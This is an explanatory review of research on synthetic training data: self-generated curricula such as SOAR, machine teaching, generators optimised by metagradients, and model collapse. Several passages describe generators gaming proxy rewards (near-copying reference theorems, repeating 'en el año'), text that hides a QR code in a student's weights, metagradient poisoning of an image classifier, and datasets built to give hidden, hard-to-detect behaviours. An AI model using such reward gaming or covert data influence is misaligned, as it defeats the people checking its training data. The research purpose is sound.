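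This makes sense for stepping stones. A model that cannot finish a hard calculus problem may still be able to write chain-rule exercises, because it has seen thousands of them. The experiment shows that a teacher can improve at teaching without improving at solving, but solving ability may still matter, since every SOAR teacher started from the same small model. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a weaker teacher, most of the student's gain disappeared.

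### Comparison with a difficulty reward

To test whether measuring the student's improvement was worth the effort, Sundaram and colleagues trained three more teachers in the same way but with a difficulty reward like Bailey and colleagues', which is highest for problems the student rarely solves. These teachers' problems became much more alike, as in R-Zero.

The measure of variety was the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022. An embedding model first turns each problem into a list of numbers, so that a program can compute how similar any two problems are. For n problems this gives an n × n table K, with 1 on the diagonal. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

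$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is roughly the number of distinct kinds of problem. For 128 problems, it is 1 if they are all identical, 128 if they have nothing in common, and 4 if they form four equal groups, with problems identical within each group and unrelated between groups.

| Source of 128 problems | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.9 |
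| SOAR teachers trained on HARP | 34.7 |
| SOAR teachers trained on MATH | 32.0 |
| Promotion questions | 28.3 |
| Difficulty-rewarded teachers | 10.8 |

The difficulty reward removed about 70% of the original variety, while SOAR's teachers kept nearly all of it. A likely reason is that SOAR rewards whole sets of exercises based on 64 varied test problems, and 64 versions of one exercise would prepare a student for few of those problems. Noise in SOAR's reward may also have helped. The difficulty reward climbed smoothly, so it pushed the teacher steadily in one direction, while SOAR's reward fluctuated and may have moved the teacher less.

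Students of the difficulty-rewarded teachers had less predictable results. One of the three teachers produced problems from which students learned little or nothing on any of the three collections, while some of the others were very effective. On each collection, the students of all four SOAR teachers followed similar learning curves. Three difficulty-rewarded teachers allow only a very rough estimate of how often such a failure happens.

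On MATH, SOAR's teachers averaged 19.1 with a standard deviation of 3.7, while the difficulty-rewarded teachers averaged 14.1 with a standard deviation of 7.5. SOAR's greater reliability is at least as notable as its higher mean. On OlympiadBench, the SOAR teachers trained on MATH did no better than the difficulty-rewarded ones. The difficulty reward had no penalty for repetition and no guide model to reject bad problems. Nobody has compared SOAR with improved versions of the difficulty reward under equal conditions.

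### Useful problems with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the generated problems. By its assessment, 65% of the promotion questions were well posed, but only 33% came with a correct answer. Teachers rewarded for difficulty supplied correct answers to 55% of their problems, but their students learned less.

Some promotion questions are sound, such as one asking for the area of a path one metre wide around a 15 by 8 metre garden (50 square metres). Others make no sense. One asks for x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y² and gives the answer 3, although the question doesn't determine y.

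In reinforcement learning, a teacher's wrong answer does damage when one of the student's attempts matches it. Suppose the right answer is 54, the teacher supplies 48, and the student gets 54 in all 32 attempts. The verifier marks every attempt wrong, so the student learns nothing from the problem. But suppose one attempt gives 48. In SOAR, a match earns 120 points and a non-matching answer in the right format usually earns 10, so that attempt gets an advantage of +110 and the other 31 get about −3.5 each.

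Those 10 points suggest that the student may also be learning to format its answers. An attempt that never reaches a properly marked final answer earns zero, so even a nonsensical problem can teach this. Formatting can't explain the whole gain, because the untrained model's problems passed the same format filter and were less reliable. The correct third of the problems may also have produced most of the gain. Correcting the answers and training another student on the same questions would test this directly, but Sundaram and colleagues don't report doing so. Their explanation is that the content and coherence of the questions matter more than the answers. The comparison with the difficulty-rewarded teachers doesn't settle this, since those teachers' problems were also much less varied.

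The finding probably doesn't carry over to supervised fine-tuning, because there the student learns to imitate the answers it is given, including the wrong ones. All of SOAR's teachers and students had 3 billion parameters, and the finding may not hold for larger models either. A stronger student would more often be right where the teacher's answer is wrong, which makes the problem useless for training, and it has less to gain from practising the format.

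Longer training on unchecked problems can also sharply reduce accuracy. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write Python programs and predict their output. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to around 70% under every reward they tried. Without it, the training set filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, so accuracy fell below 1% even when the solver's reward was based on the program's actual output.

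None of those rewards measured improvement on outside problems, so the experiment doesn't test SOAR's reward. But SOAR has its own filter, which discards every student that isn't promoted, along with the effects of a bad set of problems. A promoted student has trained on at most 256 generated problems, each from a set that had just raised scores on real ones. This may explain why the many wrong answers did little harm.

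### The cost, and cheaper estimates of improvement

One SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, and produced 128 to 256 promotion questions. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples for R1 took about 5,000 GPU-hours. This comparison slightly understates SOAR's output, because its final teacher can write more problems with little compute, and 128 of those worked about as well as the promotion questions. Still, 128 ordinary MATH problems worked slightly better on MATH and about as well on HARP, so a developer who has any suitable easier problems should use them first.

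The only independent attempt to reproduce SOAR so far did not succeed. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports one run with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter coding model. After 20 teacher steps and 109 GPU-hours, average accuracy had fallen from 46.6% to 42.2% on coding and from 40.5% to 33.2% on maths. Each step produced only two to four different reward values for 256 problems.

This is weak evidence against the method. The original runs had 200 steps, and the one described above reached its first promotion only at step 27. The reproduction also changed the recipe in five ways and used a single set of weights as both teacher and student, so anything that harmed one harmed the other. The reproduction does suggest that SOAR is hard to add to an existing training system.

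Most extensions keep the goal of measured improvement but avoid training a student to compute each reward. *CompassPlay* and *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimate how a small training step on a generated problem would change the student's performance on a set of reference problems. They compare the direction in which the problem would move the student's weights with the direction that would improve the reference score. This also gives each problem its own reward. Because the estimates cover a single step, they can miss benefits that appear only after longer training.

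The estimates seem useful, but the gains over simpler methods are moderate. Across three runs, CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward of *Absolute Zero* by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths. Calculating CompassPlay's reward takes extra time, and when each method had 69 GPU-hours, the leads were only 1.0 and 0.7 points. In INFUSER, a generator writes questions from science textbooks, with 800 real science questions as the reference. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training the generator raised the solver's maths average by 7.2 points, compared with 2.6 when the generator stayed frozen.

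The size of the reference set matters here, as it does for SOAR's noise. When Chen and colleagues cut the set from 800 questions to 100 or 200 for a smaller model, the model's overall average fell to 32.1 and 32.4, below the 33.2 it reached with a frozen generator. These were single runs and the gaps are small, but updating the generator on a poor estimate of what the student needs could well be worse than leaving it frozen.

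Using real questions only to set the reward seems to prevent the student from memorising them. Chen and colleagues trained one solver directly on the 800 questions, and it scored 86.5% on those but 38.4% on about 9,000 others from the same source. The INFUSER solver scored 41.9% on the 800 and 39.2% on the others.

A teacher can still game grounded rewards if it sees the reference problems. In a second experiment, on proofs in Lean, CompassPlay's generator received a theorem in its prompt and earned its reward for new theorems whose proofs would move the solver's weights in a similar direction. The easiest way to match a theorem is to repeat it, and by round 75 about 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the share of near-copies to below 0.5%. SOAR avoids this by hiding the hard problems from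 the teacher.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* applies the same idea to pretraining. Its generator rewrites documents and earns part of its reward from the text's estimated influence on the model being trained, and the rest from the text's quality and faithfulness to the source. Faithfulness is easy to learn early on, and the other two rewards keep the generator from producing only safe, uninformative rewrites.

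A grounded reward also depends on which student is measured. *The Assistance Dilemma* calls learning gain the right objective for a tutor but warns that training against one fixed student can fit the tutor to that student's weaknesses. SOAR's promotions update the student as it improves, but every student in its experiments was a copy of the same Llama model, so it is unknown whether its promotion questions would help a different model.

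## How optimisation changes the content of the lessons

Training examples optimised for a particular model may look odd to a person. Human teachers favour clear, typical and correct examples because those suit human learners. Training algorithms work differently, and the examples that achieve the training goal fastest can be confusing to read or false.

### The best examples for a known learner

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data for a learner whose learning algorithm the teacher knows. In ordinary machine learning, the data come first and the algorithm searches for a model that fits them. In machine teaching, the teacher starts with the model and searches for data that will produce it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the problem as

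$$\min_{D}\;\text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \text{MachineLearning}(D)$$

Here D is the training set, θ̂ is the model that the student learns from it, and η sets the size of the teacher's penalty for a large training set. As in SOAR, the student's training is nested inside the teacher's search.

Sometimes the best lesson is one a person would also choose. Suppose the student is learning a cutoff between 0 and 1, with every number below it labelled negative and every number above it positive. Finding the cutoff to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 random examples, or about ten if the student chooses which numbers to have labelled, halving the range each time. A teacher who knows the cutoff is 0.3 needs only two examples, 0.2995 (negative) and 0.3005 (positive).

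In another of their cases, the best lesson is a false one. A student fits a straight line through the origin by ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared slope and so pulls the slope towards zero. From one example (x, y) it learns the slope

$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2+\lambda}$$

If the true slope is 2, the penalty weight λ is 1 and the teacher uses x = 1, the correct label is 2, but the student learns a slope of 1. To teach a slope of 2, the teacher must give the label 4. A student without the penalty would learn a slope of 4 from the same example, so a lesson optimised for one student can mislead another.

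Even a correct example can be right for one student and wrong for another. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied students that learn in steps, as neural networks do. They showed that one update changes the squared distance between the student's weights and the target weights by

$$\eta^2 T_1 - 2\eta T_2$$

where η is now the learning rate. T₁ is the squared size of the example's gradient, which they call its difficulty. T₂ measures how well that gradient lines up with the student's remaining error, which they call its usefulness. The best example makes the whole expression as negative as possible, so it depends on the student's current weights and learning rate. Early in training gradients tend to be large, which favours easy examples, while harder ones do better near the target. This is a theoretical argument for teaching from easy to hard, but it covers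 simple models and a teacher that knows the target weights. Experiments on language models have found no such reliable order.

Optimised lessons can also suit people if the teacher uses a model of a human learner. *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching* (2020) reports an experiment in which a machine teacher chose training images for human participants, who then classified new images significantly more accurately.

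### When two networks invent a private code

The student in these examples learns in a fixed way. If the student can also adapt to the teacher, the two can develop a code that nobody else understands. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) compares two ways of training a teacher neural network and a student neural network. In both, the teacher receives a concept and the student's latest guess and produces an example, and then the student guesses again.

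Joint training adjusts the teacher and student networks together to reduce the student's error, so nothing ties an example to its usual meaning. The teacher could show a giraffe to mean "dog", and the student would learn to read it that way. Theorists of machine teaching call such arrangements coding tricks.

When Milli and colleagues trained the student and teacher in turn, they first trained the student on random examples of each concept. They then froze it and trained only the teacher. A student trained only on points inside rectangles treats each new point as lying inside the rectangle, so the teacher has to choose examples that work for such a student.

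They used four tasks, and in each the teacher trained in turn found a strategy that a person might use:

- To teach a rectangle with two points, it chose points near opposite corners.
- To teach a set of line lengths clustered around two values, it gave one length near each value.
- To teach a concept such as "red", it showed two shapes with only that property in common, for example a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one.
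- To teach a category of animals, it chose two from different branches, such as an orangutan and a siamang for "ape".

The teacher that was not trained jointly with its student chose pairs of shapes with only the required properties in common 87% of the time. Random pairs met this standard 36% of the time, and the jointly trained teacher's pairs never did. On the animal categories, the first teacher always followed the expected strategy, while the jointly trained teacher did so at most 20% of the time. The jointly trained student could still find a rectangle from two points, even though the points showed no clear pattern.

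Milli and colleagues also tested the lessons on people. In the line-length task, 30 people who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts right, compared with 8% for 30 people who saw random ones. Many participants seem to have assumed that lengths between the two examples also belonged to the concept. In the shape task, 40 people who saw the teacher's examples classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 71% for 40 people who saw random ones. The gains are statistically clear but small. Nobody showed people the jointly trained teacher's examples, so the evidence that those are harder to understand comes only from the comparison with human strategies.

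The student has to stay frozen while the teacher trains for the lessons to become easier to interpret. When Milli and colleagues first trained the student on random examples and then trained it together with the teacher, the lessons were no easier to interpret than when the two were trained together from the start.

### A separate reward for each text

Language models offer far more ways to affect a student than points and shapes do. SOAR explores them slowly, with one reward for a whole set of problems. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Dataset Policy Gradient, a method that gives each generated text its own reward.

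The generator, Llama 3.2 Instruct with 1 billion parameters, is prompted to rephrase a Wikipedia article while keeping all the content. In the largest experiment, it wrote four versions of each of 24,576 articles in every round, or 98,304 short texts. A fresh copy of the student, OpenAI's small 2019 model GPT-2, then trained on these texts for 96 updates. A program then measured a target Φ, which can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the student's weights.

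To find out how much each text contributed, the program multiplies the loss on text i by a number wᵢ. This number is always 1, so it has no effect on training, but the program can calculate how the target would change if it were slightly larger. That metagradient serves as the text's reward:

$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

GRPO then updates the generator, using the four versions of each article as one group. The student returns to its original weights, and the next round begins.

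In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) reduced the memory that metagradients need by saving only some of the student's intermediate states and rerunning parts of the training to recover the rest. Their method divides a run of T updates into k segments, divides each segment into k again, and so on. It stores on the order of k logₖ T states and does the work of 1 + logₖ T training runs. For 1,024 updates and k = 32, it stores about 64 states and does the work of three runs.

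Engstrom and colleagues found that exact metagradients were often infinite or pointed in unhelpful directions in ordinary training, because a tiny change to the set-up could change the result abruptly. They had to adjust the training procedure so that results varied more smoothly.

### What the approximation theorem assumes

Ideally, the generator would follow the gradient of the student's expected final score. When the generator's probabilities change, it writes different texts, and the student learns from those. The Dataset Policy Gradient instead keeps the existing texts and treats a higher probability of writing a text as a higher weight on that text. Doubling a text's weight pushes the student in the same direction, on average, as showing the text twice as often, but makes the updates noisier.

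Thrush and colleagues prove that the difference between the two gradients is at most of order

$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}$$

where η is the student's learning rate, B its batch size and T the number of updates. The approximation is therefore good when batches are large and the learning rate is small for the length of the run.

The proof assumes that the student trains by plain gradient descent on a smooth, convex loss (one with a single valley), that its gradients are bounded, and that the generator's probabilities change smoothly. Language models do not have convex losses, and the experiments worked best with another optimiser. So the theorem makes the reward plausible, but the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

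### The one-step case with two texts

With a single update of plain gradient descent, the reward is simple enough to calculate by hand. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on text i, the student's weights move from θ to θ′ = θ − η Σ wᵢgᵢ, and so

$$r_i = -\eta\,\nabla\Phi(\theta')\cdot g_i$$

The reward is minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Take a student with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a target gradient of (1, 0), which means that the target rises with the first weight and doesn't depend on the second. Suppose one text has the gradient (−2, 1) and another has (1, 3):

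$$r_1 = -0.1\,(1\times(-2) + 0\times 1) = 0.2 \qquad r_2 = -0.1\,(1\times 1 + 0\times 3) = -0.1$$

The first text raises the first weight by 0.2 and the second lowers it by 0.1, so the generator learns to write more texts like the first.

The second weight has no effect on the reward, so a text with the gradient (−2, 50) would also earn 0.2, even though it would lower the second weight by 5 and might damage something else the student knows. The meaning of the text can affect the reward only through its gradient.

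Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. The two texts' gradients add up to (−1, 4). Plain gradient descent would change the two weights by +0.1 and −0.4, while Adam's first step would change them by about +0.1 and −0.1. Under Adam, a text's effect therefore depends on the other texts in the batch, and the dot product alone no longer measures it.

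### A QR code in the student's weights

Thrush and colleagues chose strange targets to see how precisely text can control a student. In the largest experiment, the target was a 21-by-21-pixel QR code. Each pixel corresponded to one weight in GPT-2's output layer, and the pixel's colour determined whether that weight had to rise or fall during training. After 200 rounds, they trained GPT-2 in the ordinary way on the generator's paraphrases. Plotting which weights had risen and which had fallen produced a QR code that a phone could scan. They ran this experiment only once.

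A smaller version, a 42-pixel picture of the number 67, allowed more comparisons. Only Adam with metagradients through all 96 updates produced a perfect picture, on the second attempt. Metagradients through one or eight updates gave less stable results, and plain gradient descent failed even though the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates.

In another experiment, the target was a student's ability to predict short stories in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The articles were all in English and the prompt didn't mention translation, yet the generator switched to the right language each time. The table shows students' perplexity on new stories (lower is better) after training on 10 million tokens from various sources.

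| What the student trained on | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 134 | 204 | 89 | 129 |
| Text from the untrained generator | 141 | 218 | 97 | 145 |
| One reward per set of texts | 132 | 229 | 97 | 138 |
| Reward from a language detector | 128 | 368 | 91 | 211 |
| Metagradients, plain gradient descent | 99 | 54 | 48 | 87 |
| Metagradients, Adam | 64 | 31 | 33 | 43 |
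| Real stories in the language | 44 | 18 | 22 | 30 |

When the language detector was used as a proxy reward for Spanish, the generator learned to repeat "en el año" ("in the year") endlessly, which is Spanish but made students worse at predicting the language. Rewarding whole sets of texts by the student's final score, much as SOAR does, had little effect within the same number of rounds.

The generator for plain gradient descent never learned to write in Spanish, yet students trained on its text became much better at predicting Spanish. Its text must have helped them in some other way, possibly by matching the storytelling style of the test passages, which the Adam generator picked up before it switched to Spanish.

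### Reading the generated text

The samples from these experiments range from ordinary to incomprehensible. For the picture of 67, Thrush and colleagues show successive paraphrases of an article about Timo Gottschalk, a German rally co-driver. One from the middle of training calls him a firefighter, but the last reads normally, if slightly clumsily. A person checking it would have no reason to suspect that it helps draw a picture in another model's weights.

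When the target was instead to reduce the overall size of the weights in GPT-2's output layer, the text became incoherent. By the end, the paraphrase of the same article was a string of unrelated words that still included Gottschalk's name. The generator had no penalty for drifting from its original way of writing.

The Spanish text is readable but is no longer a paraphrase. An article about an Armenian politician became a story about a woman called Fátima, although the prompt still asked the generator to keep all the content. When the target was to predict a particular 32-character code, the generator learned to write the code followed by the steps of an unrelated algebra problem.

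In each case, the text was rewarded for a measured effect, so the optimisation favoured any change that produced that effect. A person would recognise only some of these changes as teaching. If writing in Spanish is the easiest way to produce the effect, the lessons will be readable. SOAR's problems helped students on real mathematics even though two thirds of the problems came without a correct answer. The changes can also be harmful if the target is harmful. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to choose better training data, but also to alter training images so that an image classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

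### Optimising instructions that people can read

*OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also from April, puts a readable step between the reward and the data. The model that learns from the reward reads a document and writes a rubric, a list of what a good question and answer about the document should contain. A much larger model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, follows the rubric and writes the training example. This larger model is frozen, so it keeps writing in its usual way.

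The reward estimates how training on the example would affect an 8-billion-parameter student's performance on a set of validation questions. An example that fails basic checks on format and safety gets a reward of −0.1 instead. Training also penalises the rubric writer for drifting too far from its starting point.

The estimate resembles the one-step reward but uses Adam's update and measures only the update's direction, using a cosine. This gives some protection against side effects. In the two-weight example with plain gradient descent, the text with gradient (−2, 1) would score 0.89, while the text with gradient (−2, 50) would score only 0.04 because it almost entirely affects the second weight. Fan and colleagues, however, chose the cosine because the size of Adam's updates varies.

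The sample rubrics show why readability is useful. Under a good one, for a text on medieval hospitals, questions must compare small hospices with large city hospitals, and answers must cite examples such as Santa Maria Nuova in Florence. Another requires clear questions about medieval hospitals, but its standards for answers concern political games in organisations. A reader can see that mistake in the rubric but could not find the 67 by reading paraphrases.

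The results suggest that working through instructions need not reduce performance much. Fan and colleagues tested students on six medical benchmarks, but one, MedQA, had also supplied the validation questions for the reward. On the other five, the student averaged 44.1% before training and 52.3% after. When ratings of the text's quality replaced the influence reward, the best average was 49.7%.

The OptimSyn paper also compares its method with Montessori-Instruct, which uses influence to train the model that writes the examples. With a smaller frozen generator than in the main experiment, OptimSyn averaged 49.9% on the same five benchmarks, while two versions of Montessori-Instruct averaged 43.7% and 47.1%. This is the closest available comparison between optimising instructions and optimising examples, but the developers of one of the methods ran it, and it measures accuracy, not how easily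 people can understand the data.

### How well each limit is supported

Training the teacher and student in turn has the cleanest evidence, because Milli and colleagues changed only the order of training and got interpretable lessons on all four tasks. But the networks were small, the concepts were simple and people already had good strategies for teaching them. The Dataset Policy Gradient also prevents the generator and student from developing a shared code, by returning the student to the same weights each round, yet it still produced hidden pictures and nonsensical text. Preventing a shared code therefore doesn't ensure readable lessons when the student responds to things that people don't notice.

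Penalties for implausible text prevent some failures. In the Reinforcement-Learned Teachers experiments, removing such a penalty led the teacher to copy solutions into its explanations. A similar penalty would probably have stopped the word salad, though Thrush and colleagues didn't test one. It would be much less effective against the QR code. The code has 441 pixels, so it contains at most 441 bits, and the student trained on 98,304 texts. In principle, each text needs to carry only about 0.0045 bits of the pattern, which is a very slight preference for some wordings over others. The generator surely changed its wording by more than that, but a penalty strict enough to exclude such patterns would leave the generator almost no room to learn.

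When instructions are optimised, a frozen model writes the data, so the exact wording is harder to control. That is a good reason to expect fewer hidden effects, but nobody has tested it. Fan and colleagues used only ordinary targets, such as medical questions, for which a direct method might also have produced readable text. A stronger test would give both methods a target like the QR code.

A teacher can also be restricted to choosing from existing examples, which Zhu and colleagues recommend for human students because artificial ones may look nonsensical. Every example is then real and readable, but the selection can still have an effect that is not visible in any single example. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of building datasets that give a student an unrelated behaviour, such as talking as if it lived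 in the nineteenth century. One method was a version of the Dataset Policy Gradient. Another, which only filtered an existing dataset, succeeded for four of the eight behaviours.

Ye and colleagues also tested how well people can predict a dataset's effects by reading it. They asked machine learning researchers to choose, from a list of eight, a behaviour that a dataset would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%. The team had searched for datasets with surprising effects, so these figures don't show how often ordinary synthetic data has hidden effects. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training.

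Training a different student on the same data doesn't reliably remove the effects either. Ye and colleagues found their datasets with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but 72% also worked on all five other models they tried. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, 53% worked on all five.

A measure that the optimisation never used is a more dependable check on the student. The search used a cheap model to judge whether a student showed the intended behaviour, and produced 9,119 candidate datasets. When a stronger model judged the same students' responses, 28% of the candidates no longer met the standard.

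## Why repeated training on model output loses information

If a student model writes the training data for its successor, the successor learns the student's errors, including any it picked up from its own training data, and adds more. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) named the resulting decline "model collapse", after a failure in which older image generators end up producing only a few kinds of picture.

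*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the original data, its rarest content. In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

Other researchers define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some definitions count any rise in a model's error on real data as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same chart of image quality.

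The risk of collapse comes from a chain of models in which each passes its errors to the next. Synthetic data alone is not enough to cause collapse. In the theory of *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model that trains only on another model's output stays stable if that other model learns only from stable sources.

### Three sources of error

Information is lost mainly because each model learns from a finite sample. Any finite dataset contains too much of some things, too little of others and none of many rare ones. This error would vanish with unlimited data.

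A model may also be unable to represent the data, no matter how much there is. A single bell curve fitted to temperatures from January and July peaks at spring temperatures, which occur in neither month. Training can be imperfect too, because the optimiser or the training objective may lead to a worse model than the network could represent.

The misfit to January and July happens only once, since a second bell curve can represent the first one perfectly, but sampling adds a new error every generation. A more expressive model doesn't necessarily help, because it can also fit the random quirks of the sample more closely.

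### How a rare event disappears

Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model generates 1,000 examples. The chance that none of them contains the event is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model simply copies the frequencies in its training data, it gives any event missing from that data a probability of zero. Later samples then can't contain the event, so the loss is permanent unless somebody adds data from outside.

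An event that survives the first round can still disappear later. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens when every dataset has the same size. For a rare event that occurs c times in the original data, the chance that it has gone after k generations is approximately

$$e^{-c\,g_k} \quad\text{where}\quad g_1 = 1,\;\; g_{k+1} = 1-e^{-g_k}$$

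An event that occurs once has a 53% chance of disappearing within two generations and an 84% chance of disappearing within ten. An event that occurs ten times has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten generations, and for one that occurs 100 times the chance is negligible.

Averaged over many chains of models, the event's share stays at 1 in 1,000. In the 16% of chains where it survives ten generations, it has become about six times as common. But a developer has only one chain and will probably lose the event.

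If this continues for long enough, only one event remains. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number of successive models this takes grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and would be in the trillions for today's text collections. But a large dataset doesn't protect the rarest content in the same way, because a fact that appears once in a trillion tokens still has a 37% chance of being absent from the next trillion.

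Real language models don't copy frequencies exactly. They give every token some probability, and they generalise, so a model can describe a giraffe in a canoe without having read about one. But it can't work out an obscure person's date of birth from other people's biographies. Arbitrary facts like this are probably the most at risk of being lost.

A count of a rare category can also miss losses within it. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained a small generator of clothing images, adding noise to some of its output between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had blurred the real bags and caused the classifier to mistake other clothes for bags.

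### How a bell curve narrows

A bell curve has only two settings, its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 100 numbers and then draws 100 new numbers for the next. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the settings that make the observed numbers most probable, gives the variance

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\bar x)^2$$

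The result is slightly too small on average, because the points lie closer to their own mean x̄ than to the true one. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, recall the standard result that it averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With 100 numbers that is 99%, and after 100 generations the average is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A typical chain retains less variance than this average. The median variance is about 13% of the original, and the average is higher because a few chains have unusually large variance. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the 100 generations. The resulting distribution is narrow and centered in the wrong place, which makes it a small-scale example of late collapse.

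Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A 50% rise and a 50% fall, in either order, leave the variance at 75% of where it started. Over many generations, the variance approaches zero in nearly every chain, while in a few it grows large enough to keep the average the same.

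Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated this 10,000 times with 100 numbers per generation, an unbiased variance estimate and a known mean. After 100 generations, the variance had fallen below 5% of its original value in about 10% of chains. After 500 generations, it had fallen that far in over 70% of chains. In the most extreme chain at that point, the variance had grown more than 10,000-fold.

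Larger samples slow the loss. With a million numbers per generation instead of 100, the maximum-likelihood curve would lose on average only 0.01% of its variance in 100 generations. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse from sampling alone takes a long time when datasets are large and the fitting is close to optimal. If a large model degrades within a few generations, something other than random loss is probably contributing.

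### The 2024 language-model experiment

The best-known experiment on text is in the 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on real articles from the collection. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real text.

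To make the next dataset, the researchers cut the real training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then trained the next model on the continuations, which formed a dataset of the same size. They repeated this for nine generations, with five runs in each of two settings.

In one setting, the models trained for five epochs (passes over the data) and kept no original text. The paper describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means a rise of that size above 34, since its chart extends to 60. In the other setting, the models trained for ten epochs, and each generation's data included a random 10% of the original text. Performance fell only slightly, and the scale of that chart ends at 42. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping original text, because the number of epochs also changed.

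The paper plots the perplexity of each generation but doesn't list the values. Schaeffer and colleagues say the curves in the 2023 version rise at first, then fall to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. That is a smaller rise than 20 to 28 points, but in both accounts the models kept much of what they had learned from fine-tuning.

The samples look worse than the scores do. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about revival architecture, the fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth described jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have written.

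Some of the repetition may come from the way the models generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations while looking for the most probable one, and which tends to produce repeated phrases. When they penalised repetition, perplexity doubled. They take this as evidence that repetition did not cause the collapse, but the test is inconclusive because the penalty also made the models' text less natural.

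The experiment differs from a modern pipeline in several ways. It used a tiny model and repeated fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and, unlike in DeepSeek's loop, nobody checked or selected the generated text. The main results also come from runs that discarded all the original training text after the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues object that existing internet text remains available after each model is trained, and keeping old data changes the outcome a great deal.

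The experiment was less severe than a closed loop in one respect, because every continuation began with real Wikipedia text. It is good evidence that repeated training on raw output can degrade a small model, but it gives little basis for predicting whether a frontier model would degrade, or how fast.

### Errors that always point the same way

Random errors partly cancel, while systematic errors in the same direction add up. A hundred steps, each equally likely to go left or right, typically end about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps to the left end a hundred steps away. Xu and colleagues found the same difference in repeated training. To keep a bell curve's mean from drifting, the dataset has to grow slightly faster than linearly with the generation number. In their example with a systematic error, it has to grow faster than the square of that number.

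Sampling settings often introduce such an error. Developers commonly lower a model's temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier, or cut off the least likely tokens. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a model uses one of two words 90% of the time and the other 10%. At a temperature of 0.8, the second word's share falls to 6.0%. If each successor learns the word frequencies in its training data perfectly and samples at the same temperature, the share falls to 1.4% after three generations and 0.12% after five. Unlimited data would not prevent this, because the sampler distorts the frequencies before the next model trains on them.

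Image models have a similar problem. Diffusion models produce images by gradually removing noise, and *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that truncation in this process causes a steady drift even when training introduces no error.

### Each learner's own biases

A model's design and earlier training also make some patterns easier to learn than others. Research on how languages evolve can help predict how this affects repeated training. When people learn an artificial language from one another in a chain, each learner makes small changes that make it easier to learn, and the language gradually becomes more regular.

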